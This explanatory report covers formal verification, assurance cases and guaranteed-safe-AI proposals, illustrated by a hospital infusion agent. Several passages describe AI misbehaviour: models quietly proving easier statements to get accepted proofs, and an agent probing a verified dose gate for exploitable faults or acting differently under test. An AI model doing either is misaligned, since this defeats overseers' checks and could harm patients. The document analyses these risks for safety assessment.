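Faults in a checker's core are harder to find. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Lean's core checker had skipped part of its type check for certain data types that refer to themselves. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

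nanoda did not have the fault in Lean. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. This limits what a second checker can offer. An honest proof is unlikely to trigger two different faults by accident, but a producer who is looking for faults can combine them. Assessors who can't assume good faith should use the latest version of each checker, and keep the proof so that they can check it again after every repair.

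Lean's recommended tool for suspicious proofs, comparator, prevents a cruder attack in which the producer's code interferes with the checker. It runs the producer's files in a sandbox, exports the definitions and proofs as inert text, and compares the theorem with a statement that the assessor keeps in a trusted file. According to the Lean Language Reference, this protected comparator users from the other core fault repaired that July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Collatz proof, however, relied on a fault that can still be exploited after the export.

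Developers of Lean checkers also share a collection of test proofs, some of which every checker must reject. One of the tests, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, derives a contradiction in checkers that take the shortcut of concluding that A equals C once they have established that A equals B and B equals C. Lean's internal notion of equality doesn't always allow this step. Machine Logic mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well.

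People can sometimes spot a bad proof that the checkers accept. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max is betting that an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator within a year and then take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Thomas points out that if someone writes Kumar's malformed data type back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the core checker sees it. But he also worries about a small trick inside a very large proof, and AI systems can now write a hundred million lines.

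### A deployed object that differs from the proved one

The mismatch in Lean's string function that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem can also affect ordinary verified programs. A program proved never to reveal any of a text could have revealed all of it, because the proof covers the function's logical definition, while users run the compiled code. Trail of Bits found the mismatch in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Testers can look for such mismatches by applying Csmith's method to a single function, running its definition and its compiled code on the same inputs, including absurd ones, and comparing the results. A similar mismatch arises if a tool verifies a neural network using exact numbers but the deployed network rounds them.

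Sometimes the proof is about a different design from the one in use. WireGuard is a protocol for encrypted network connections. Dowling and Paterson proved a version of it secure, but they added a message that the real protocol doesn't send so that they could use standard proof techniques. Murray and van Oorschot could not tell from the proof whether the extra message stops an attack or only makes the proof easier. They used Virgil Gligor's term "dangling proof" for a proof about something nobody has deployed. Comparing the messages in the proof with a recording of real network traffic would reveal the difference.

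A proof or formal specification of a protocol also doesn't cover the programs that people write from it. Raft has a formal specification, yet *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes faults in several programs based on it. If the proof is about a particular program, the producer can publish a cryptographic hash of the exact file, and the assessor can compare it with the hash of the installed file.

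### When an AI system writes the proofs

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs limited how much software people could verify. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

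The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with random inputs. Each library there has small test programs that pass the fuzzer's data to it. A fuzzer can try only some inputs, whereas Claude proved a statement of this form for 239 such entry points:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

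The limit applies to the length of the input, not to the numbers written in it, so files like the 156-byte ZIP archive are well within it. The proofs are about compiled code, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that their premises include a model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux environment. Some libraries contained bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to patch them before it could prove anything about those libraries, so the theorem holds only for the patched versions. A company that runs an older release, or a build for an Intel processor, is running code that the proofs do not cover.

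*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totalling 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to if the checker is sound and the statement being proved is right. Here the statement is easy to judge because it is the same for every library, like a safety policy in proof-carrying code, and because the test programs already existed. It is also modest, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it.

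Proving that the decoder returns the right picture requires a specification written for that decoder. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI system can try again. He expects defining the specification to become the difficult part. When a proof attempt fails, an AI system can correct the program, look for a better proof or weaken the statement, and the checker will accept the result in each case. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Max, who is betting that a flawed proof will get past the experts, argues that training makes this worse, because developers reward models for proofs that the checker accepts.

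Suppose an AI system writes this function for the infusion pump, together with its specification and proof:

```
// requires limit >= 0
// ensures  res <= limit
func safeDose(requested int, limit int) (res int) {
    if requested > limit { return limit }
    return requested
}
```

The code is sensible, but a function that always returns 0 meets the same specification, and a patient who needs the drug would get none. A second condition, that the result equals the requested dose whenever that dose is within the limit, excludes that function. A specification can also rule out nothing. If its precondition required the limit to be both below 0 and above 100, no input would satisfy the precondition, and any function could be proved to meet the specification.

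The danger is greater when one model writes both the program and the specification. The redundancy between the two protected the distributed protocols because errors in the code were unlikely to match errors in the specification. If a model misreads the limit on a single dose as a limit per hour, it will probably make the same mistake in both places, and the checker will accept the result. Csmith could rely on majority votes because different teams had written the compilers, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test program.

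Proofs that take people little effort may also lack a benefit of those that take a lot. Murray and van Oorschot quote the view that verified code is robust mostly because people had to understand the problem to prove anything. An AI system can provide part of this benefit by reporting the bugs it finds, as Claude did, but the people responsible for the product don't learn as much about it.

Several checks can expose a weak or empty specification:

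- **Break the program.** Replace the body of safeDose with `return 0` and try to verify it again. IronFleet's verifier finds most of its proofs automatically, so this takes little work there. In Lean, the old proof will usually fail on the changed program whatever the specification is, so the tester has to ask for a new one. If an AI system finds it, the specification is too weak. If it doesn't, that is only mild reassurance.
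- **Prove something about the specification.** A proof that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition rules out the empty case. One can also ask whether two different results could both be acceptable for the same input. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request could take the counter to any value, which exposed the missing protection against duplicates without any change to the code.
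- **Fix the statement first.** If the assessor keeps the agreed statement in a trusted file, comparator will detect a producer who has proved something easier. It can't detect an error in the agreed statement.
- **Have someone else write the tests.** Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification write the tests for it. The two bettors would treat each new definition in a formal proof with as much suspicion as a new axiom, because a theorem can look right and still rest on a definition that makes it trivial.

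Somebody still has to read the specification, and AI has done less to reduce that work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher on formal methods, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took him about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. At that rate, one expert would need about two years to read a hundred specifications of similar depth.

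## Arguing from a verified component to a safe system

An assessor of the infusion pump wants to know whether a patient could receive a dangerous dose. A proof about the pump's kernel helps answer this only as part of a larger argument. The writer of the safety case has to state each assumption of the proof as a claim and give evidence for it, then argue separately that meeting the specification helps prevent a dangerous dose.

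### Where the proof goes

Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a compact pattern for a result from a model checker, a program that explores the states a design can reach. The claim is that a device in an alarm state eventually reaches a safe state, which engineers write as:

*G(Alarm ⇒ F(Safe))*

Here G means "at every moment" and F means "now or later". Three claims support this one: the formula expresses what the engineers meant, the model checker found no violation, and that result is a good reason to believe there are none. The tool's output supports only the second. The other two depend on expert opinion, and an expert may well object to this formula because it sets no deadline. A device that took a week to reach the safe state would satisfy it.

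NASA makes a similar separation for runtime monitors, small programs that watch a drone or rover and trigger a response when something goes wrong. Engineers write the monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each translation by proving that, at every time step, the C code calls the same response functions with the same arguments as the original monitor. The tool took just under a year to build and exposed several compiler bugs. One example monitor averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. The proof covers the translation of these thresholds into C, but not whether they are the right thresholds.

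In another NASA-supported project, Basir, Fischer and Denney turned the proofs themselves into safety cases. *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs* starts from proofs that an automatic prover found for part of an attitude control system. It gives a GSN template for each rule of logic the prover could use. The rule's conclusion becomes a goal, the rule becomes the strategy, and its premises become the subgoals.

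The most useful product of this conversion is a list of assumptions. A prover is given every available assumption, but a given proof may need only a few. Basir and colleagues trace the proof from its leaves to its root to find which assumptions it used. In their example, an engineer had stated that a number in the program represents an angular velocity. If it represented something else, the proof would still be valid, but its conclusion might be false of the program. An assessor who sees that assumption in the safety case can ask the engineer how they know it is true.

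Basir and colleagues found the rest of the conversion less successful because it produced far too much detail. For example, the prover had shown that 3 is at most 5 by way of 4, so this fact became a small tree of goals. The team planned to collapse such steps. For an AI-written proof of a million lines, only the list of assumptions is likely to be worth putting in the safety case.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, treats a proof as a calculation performed outside the argument and supplied as evidence (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). This evidence first supports a claim about what someone measured, such as "the checker accepted a proof that this code satisfies this specification". A second step goes from that claim to one that is useful in the case, such as "the controller never commands more than the limit". The second step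 needs its own justification, including reasons to trust the tool and to believe that the specification means the same thing as the useful claim.

When an argument divides a claim into parts, Assurance 2.0 also requires a side-claim that the division is sound. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a typical division, in which the argument addresses each identified hazard in turn and one goal is "Hazard H1 has been eliminated". A proof can support such a goal. The side-claim is that the list of identified hazards contains every hazard, alone and in combination, and support for it has to come from a careful hazard analysis.

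Rushby had earlier accepted inductive steps in an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is stricter. If the lower claims merely suggest the higher one, the writer should add the missing claim, even if there is no evidence for it yet. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. The writer must answer each defeater, change the system, or record the doubt and explain why it is tolerable. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it suits formal evidence well because it requires the argument to include every premise it depends on, rather than leaving some in footnotes.

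### An AI agent confined by a verified kernel

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent plan drug infusions. The agent runs on a computer with a verified seL4 kernel, and a separate controller program drives the pump. The agent may write only to a memory region R, which holds its working data and a mailbox for dose requests. The harm H is that a patient receives more than the safe maximum of a drug within an hour because of something the agent did.

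The kernel's integrity theorem, applied to this design, establishes that the agent's program makes no write outside R. Eight claims lead from there to "the agent cannot cause H":

| | Claim | Support | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the kernel's model, the agent's program never writes outside R | Integrity theorem | Yes |
| 2 | The running machine behaves as the models in both proofs do | File hashes, chip fault lists, boot-code review, device tests | **No** |
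| 3 | The controller's code and data, and the pump's control registers, lie outside R | Review of the memory map and access rights | **No** |
| 4 | The mailbox is the agent's only route to the pump | Review of every device, network link and shared database | **No** |
| 5 | Whatever the mailbox contains, the controller commands no more than its stored limit in any hour | Separate proof about the controller | Yes |
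| 6 | The stored limit is right for this patient | Pharmacist's review, identity checks | **No** |
| 7 | The pump delivers what the controller commands | Calibration and failure data | **No** |
| 8 | The agent cannot cause an overdose by any route except this pump | Hazard analysis, trials with staff | **No** |

If all eight claims are true, the agent cannot cause H. Claims 1 and 2 confine the agent's writes on the real machine, and claim 3 puts the controller and the pump out of reach of those writes. Claim 4 leaves the mailbox as the only route to the pump. Claims 5 to 7 ensure that no message in the mailbox makes the pump deliver an overdose, and claim 8 covers everything else.

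Claim 2 is harder to support for an AI agent than for most programs because a large model usually runs on an accelerator chip, which raises the same DMA problem as a network card. Someone has to show that an IOMMU or a verified driver restricts the accelerator to R as well.

Claim 4 fails if the agent can edit the patient database that the controller gets its limit from. The agent could then raise the limit without writing anything outside R on its own machine. An IT department could make this possible a year after installation by giving the agent an account on the database, and all the proofs would still be valid.

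For claim 5, the specification has to match the harm. The function safeDose caps each request, so with a cap of 5 mg it would allow 20 requests in an hour, or 100 mg. The controller needs a specification about time:

*At every time t, the doses commanded in the 60 minutes before t add up to at most L.*

Claim 8 covers what people do. For example, the agent might tell a nurse that the patient is in pain and needs another 5 mg, given by hand. Nobody has a specification of how nurses respond to such advice. Forbidding the agent to message staff would make the claim easier to support, but it would also make the agent less useful. The agent could also delay a needed dose by flooding the mailbox with requests. Too little of a drug can kill too, so this is a different hazard, with its own branch of the argument.

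Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to judge how much the kernel proof contributes to each claim. They ask how much more likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false, and one measure of this, from I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, is:

*log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )*

Let E be the checker's acceptance of the kernel proof. E would be almost impossible if claim 1 were false, so the measure is large and the proof is excellent evidence for claim 1. But the proof would exist whether or not nurses follow bad advice, so E is practically as probable if claim 8 is false as if it is true. The ratio of those two probabilities is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0, so the proof is practically no evidence for claim 8.

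### Adding up the doubt

Six of the eight claims have no proof. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each of the six and certain of both proofs. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, limits the chance that at least one claim is false:

*P(at least one is false) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06*

The total doubt is 6 per cent if no two of the claims can be false together. If the claims are independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent. If they can only be false all at once, it is 1 per cent. An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts are related should use 6 per cent. This is the doubt about the argument. The chance of an overdose may be much lower, because a false premise doesn't always lead to harm.

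Better proofs would hardly change the result. If the assessor had a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each of the two proofs, the total doubt would be 6.2 per cent, and perfect proofs would lower it by only 0.2 points. Halving the doubt about the other six claims would lower it by 3 points. To get the total below 1 per cent, even with perfect proofs, the doubt about those six claims would have to average less than about 0.17 per cent.

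Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the sum of doubts and no longer recommend it for general use. In a large case, the total doubt becomes so high that confidence in the top claim is always very low, almost regardless of the argument. They take an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), where the claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of cyber attack, then revise the safety case, then remove the system, and the confidences in these steps are 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts add up to 115 per cent, so the method leaves no confidence in the claim. Each later figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the confidences should be multiplied, which gives about 22 per cent.

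Their report compares several formulas on one example, an argument with three supporting claims held at 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
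| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The premises of a proof belong in the first row, or in the second if an assessor can show that they are independent. All of them must hold, so confidence in one cannot make up for doubt about another. Averaging ignores the number of premises, and would give 99 per cent for the six claims about the agent or for sixty such claims.

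Multiplying doubts is useful one level down, where two kinds of evidence support the same premise. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, tests give 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the methods are different enough, overall confidence falls to about 89.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent from tests alone.

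Many specialists distrust such numbers. Graydon and Holloway, whose work Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, and leaves open whether Assurance 2.0's probabilities are worth the effort. The 1 per cent in the agent example is also invented. The arithmetic is still a good guide to where the next month of work should go, which for most verified components will be the premises.

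### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

A long argument gets weaker as doubts add up, but a second safeguard can make the system itself stronger, and a proof has a special role there. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

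Engineers can't calculate how often two ordinary channels will fail together by multiplying their failure rates. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that makes one channel fail is more likely to make the other fail too. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more often than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

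*P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)*
*= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)*
*= p_A × p_B*

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does. The last line holds because a fault in B does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, both channels fail on at most 0.00001 of demands, or one in 100,000.

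The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share very little machinery.
- Testers have measured A's failure rate on demands chosen as they occur in real use, and can tell reliably when A has failed.
- "Perfect" means that B never allows the critical failure. A valid proof isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong, so p_B has to include doubts about the specification and the other premises. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible.
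- The assessor has made separate allowance for causes that could defeat both channels at once.

If C is the probability of such a common cause, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit recommended for British nuclear systems. This doubles the bound to about 0.00002. Reducing p_B a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, would then only halve the bound, because C would remain.

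In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines. Two computers managed its fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. That computer could not send its commands to the pumps. An independent device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. The fuel control and the backup alarm were therefore disabled by a common cause, because a computer that could not send commands still counted as healthy.

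Assessors also rarely know p_A and p_B exactly, and a bad test result for A may lower their opinion of the requirements that both channels share, so their beliefs about p_A and p_B are not independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, continues the work on this dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 0.0001 can be 85 per cent sure that their product is below 0.00000001.

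### When channel A is an AI agent

The result seems well suited to AI, with a powerful agent as channel A and a small verified gate as channel B. In the hospital, A would fail by requesting an overdose, and the gate would be the controller's hourly limit. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to systems like this, in which a simple monitor can stop a complex channel. But they had aircraft in mind, and an AI agent could violate the result's conditions in ways that aircraft software does not.

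The most serious breach affects the last line of the derivation. A capable agent, unlike a fault in reactor software, might search for faults in the backup system. Suppose a large dose would serve one of the agent's goals, and it tries unusual requests and finds one that the gate lets through. Whether A fails now depends on whether B has a fault. If the agent finds and uses the fault in half the cases where B is imperfect, the probability that both fail is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, 500 times the original bound. Kernel isolation stops the agent from altering the gate, but not from probing it through the mailbox. The hospital could reduce the danger by suspending the agent after its first refused request.

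The measured failure rate may also be wrong. An agent may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, a supplier may replace the model, and an attacker may choose inputs that never occurred in the tests. In each case the tests no longer represent real demands, so 0.001 is no longer a valid estimate of p_A.

The agent and the gate are also likely to share causes of failure. If one AI model wrote both the agent's planning code and the gate's specification, it may have misread the hourly limit in both. If the gate gets the patient's weight from the agent, a wrong weight makes both fail, even though the gate's code is flawless.

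Finally, the system must have a safe state. A reactor can shut down, but a pump that stops delivering a heart drug may kill the patient. Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary intervention as a separate kind of failure, for which the monitor alone is responsible. If unnecessary interventions have severe consequences, the monitor needs either a much stronger claim to perfection or a very low rate of false alarms.

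### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of the unproved claims about the hospital agent concern things outside the computer. Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that tries to bring such things into the proof. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others set it out in 2024. It has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
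- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- A **verifier** provides a certificate that the AI system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

A textbook model of a drug in the blood shows how the three fit together. Let c be the concentration, u the infusion rate, V the volume in which the drug spreads, and k the rate at which the body removes it. The world model is:

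*dc/dt = u/V − k × c*

The specification is that c never exceeds 1 mg per litre. Suppose V is 50 litres, k is 0.2 per hour, and a gate limits u to 10 mg per hour. If c reached 1, the drug would enter at a rate of at most 10/50 = 0.2 and leave at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so c could not rise further. A patient who starts below the limit therefore stays within it, whatever the agent requests. This calculation is the certificate, and a checker can verify it without knowing anything about the agent.

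Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued for a more sweeping version in *Provably safe systems*, in which powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that can run nothing else. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would extract them and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Laboratories, drones and chip factories would act only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the action complied with published rules. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

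Their main reason is that a proof doesn't depend on the good intentions of whoever supplies it. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it can't prove a falsehood or do "what is provably impossible". Proofs are also easy to check, and they mention a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. Tests and training offer no comparable protection, because an intelligent adversary can look for cases that the tests and training missed.

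"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) also argues that no approach without proof will do. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. The argument is sound for a fully specified finite machine, where checking every state would count as a proof, though perhaps one too long to complete. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. A system with a proof can also be unsafe, because the violation may lie outside the axioms. For example, seL4's integrity theorem can be true while a network card overwrites the kernel.

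### Modelling bodies, machines and people

Tegmark and Omohundro assert that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Critics reject this for most systems that matter, arguing that the physical world is too complicated, and too little of it is known, for a proof about a model to guarantee anything about reality.

The drug model shows the difficulty on a small scale. In a patient with failing kidneys, k might be 0.05 instead of 0.2. At 10 mg per hour, the concentration would then rise towards 10/(50 × 0.05) = 4 mg per litre, four times the limit, even though the certificate would still be correct for a patient with k = 0.2. The designers could make the guarantee more trustworthy by proving safety for every k down to 0.05, but the gate would then have to limit everyone to 2.5 mg per hour, which may be too little to treat most patients.

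A model can also fail during an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor was designed on the assumption that the aircraft could not really roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so it treated faster readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The roll was real, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" is the wrong standard for the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for. That match is better in some situations than in others, so engineers should measure its reliability.

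Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that engineers already handle a complicated world by designing things that are easier to predict. Chip designers follow rules with generous margins so that they don't have to model every atom. The same approach can narrow the claim to be proved. Nobody can prove that a strand of DNA is harmless to people from its sequence alone, because that would take a model of human biology. But a biosafety board can approve a list of sequences, and a proof can show that a synthesis machine makes only those. This is a good answer for the machine, and the proof has the same role as one of "no write outside R". The board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe remains unproved.

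People are harder to include in a world model. A model that lets the nurse do anything can't rule out her giving an overdose by hand, and one that assumes she ignores bad advice assumes what the safety case is supposed to show. Physical quantities such as k have plausible ranges, but there is no accepted range for how persuasive a future AI system might be. Defenders can again narrow the claim by restricting the agent to dose requests in a fixed format that only the controller reads. This works for an infusion pump, but not for an assistant whose purpose is to talk to people.

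Critics also object that large neural networks are too complex to verify. Defenders answer that a gate needs a proof about each proposed action, not about the network that proposed it. Critics also doubt that such restricted systems would survive competition, since a company can easily turn a tool that answers questions into an agent that acts. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with a worldwide hardware standard, so their guarantee also depends on governments and chip makers. Defenders also worry that small models on ordinary phones may become dangerous, which would make hardware control much harder.

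Adding probabilities to a world model can make it more realistic, but the model may still be wrong. Suppose a certificate proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million if the model is right, and an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. By the union bound, the overall chance of harm could be as high as 1.0001 per cent, almost all of it due to the possibility that the model is wrong.

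### The programme in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro correctly expected AI to take over the work of finding proofs. In 2023 they could cite a system that proved 82.6 per cent of a set of known theorems, and by 2026 Claude was proving security properties of real software. Specifications and world models have not advanced as much. The most capable models on the market are still neural networks, and no industry standard requires chips to run only models that come with a proof.

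The main public funder is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which initially budgeted £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA planned to have advanced AI systems search for proofs and simple programs check the resulting certificates, so that nobody would have to trust the AI systems. The programme was aimed at cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

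*Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, from the ARIA-funded non-profit Zeroth Research, describes plans for certificates that cover systems with random behaviour. Mirco Giacobbe, a member of the team, cites work on supermartingale certificates as a precedent. Such a certificate is a function that gives every state of the system a danger score of at least 0, and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. If a checker confirms that the average score never rises as the system runs, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. For example, a system that starts at 0.001 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming unsafe, if the model of the system is right.

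A neural network can learn the function, and the check doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The team says its biggest challenge is the "curse of dimensionality": the work grows very quickly with the number of quantities in the model. Its examples include power grids, supply chains, robots and aircraft electronics. Engineers have usable equations for much of that equipment, so it is a better place to try the method than a conversation with a nurse.

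## Proving a network's accuracy from an explanation of how it works

A gate like the infusion pump's dose limit works without any proof about the AI system behind it. An interpretability proof, by contrast, is a proof about a neural network's behaviour, built from an explanation of how its weights produce that behaviour. The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove that small networks reach at least a certain accuracy.

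### A computation that never overstates accuracy

Their theorems have this form:

*E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b*

M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, and f scores the network's output. E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs, and b is the proved bound. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues used this score and made every valid input equally likely.

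The proof has two parts. C is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a general argument that this number is never too high:

*For every network M′ of this architecture, C(M′) ≤ the accuracy of M′.*

Running C on a network's weights gives the bound b for that network. The complete proof is Q together with a record of that run.

Two extreme choices of C need no explanation of the network. If C always returns 0, Q is obviously true, but the bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to rule out anything of interest. If C runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, the bound is exact, but the proof is as long as an exhaustive test. A compact proof is shorter than the exhaustive one and still gives a useful bound.

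Q covers every set of weights, including those of networks that the explanation doesn't fit. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound poor but can't make it false, just as a wrong loop invariant in proof-carrying code leads to a rejected package.

Gross and colleagues wrote the theorems and proofs of Q for people to read, and ran C as ordinary numerical software. Their paper includes no records of those runs, and they estimate each proof's length from the number of arithmetic operations C performs. To turn this work into a certificate, someone would have to write Q in a formal language and have a proof checker confirm C's arithmetic. Until then, a reader has to trust the written argument and the numerical library, and trust that the code for C matches its description on paper. Q is also about exact numbers, but the software rounds them, and Gross and colleagues leave this gap to later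 work.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and training used less than 2.5 per cent of them. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

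The network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Most of the score comes from attention, which the network divides among the four numbers. Each number affects the scores in proportion to its share. A direct path adds a smaller contribution that depends only on the last number.

By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues arrived at this explanation:

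- **Larger numbers get more attention.** Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.
- **Attention copies.** Full attention to a number raises that number's own score about 22 points above the average of the others. This can fail for numbers up to about 6, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.
- **The direct path is weak.** It typically changes a score by about 2.5 points.

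For the input 17, 52, 8, 50, the 52 gets about 92 per cent of the attention, about 12 times as much as the 50, and the other two numbers get almost none. The score for 52 is therefore higher than the score for 50 by about (0.92 − 0.08) × 22, or 18 points. The direct path is likely to change this gap by far less than that.

The input 51, 51, 52, 51 is harder. The three 51s together get 46.6 per cent of the attention, so 52 leads by only about (0.534 − 0.466) × 22, or 1.5 points, and the direct path could reverse that lead. A proof has to account for every input as close as this one, and "It looks for the largest number and copies it", though a fair summary of the network, doesn't show how many there are.

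### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The next proof is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64. It relies on a theorem about "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every pure sequence made from an input's numbers with the same largest and last numbers, it is also right on that input.

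For 17, 52, 8, 50, these pure sequences include 17, 52, 17, 50 and 8, 52, 8, 50. Roughly, the theorem works because attention takes an average, so a mixture of 17s and 8s can't be more harmful than the worse of the two alone. This leaves on the order of 64³, or 262,144, combinations to check. For each one, C assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts any input it can't verify as an error.

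The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they don't go through all the combinations of three numbers. They have to bound parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases, so the resulting bound can be far below the true minimum. Suppose one part contributes 10 points when a number y is 1 and nothing when y is 2. Another part contributes 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, give or take 1 point. The total is always at least 9. But the first part's minimum is 0 (at y = 2) and the second's is −1 (at y = 1), so adding them gives a bound of −1, even though y can't have both values at once.

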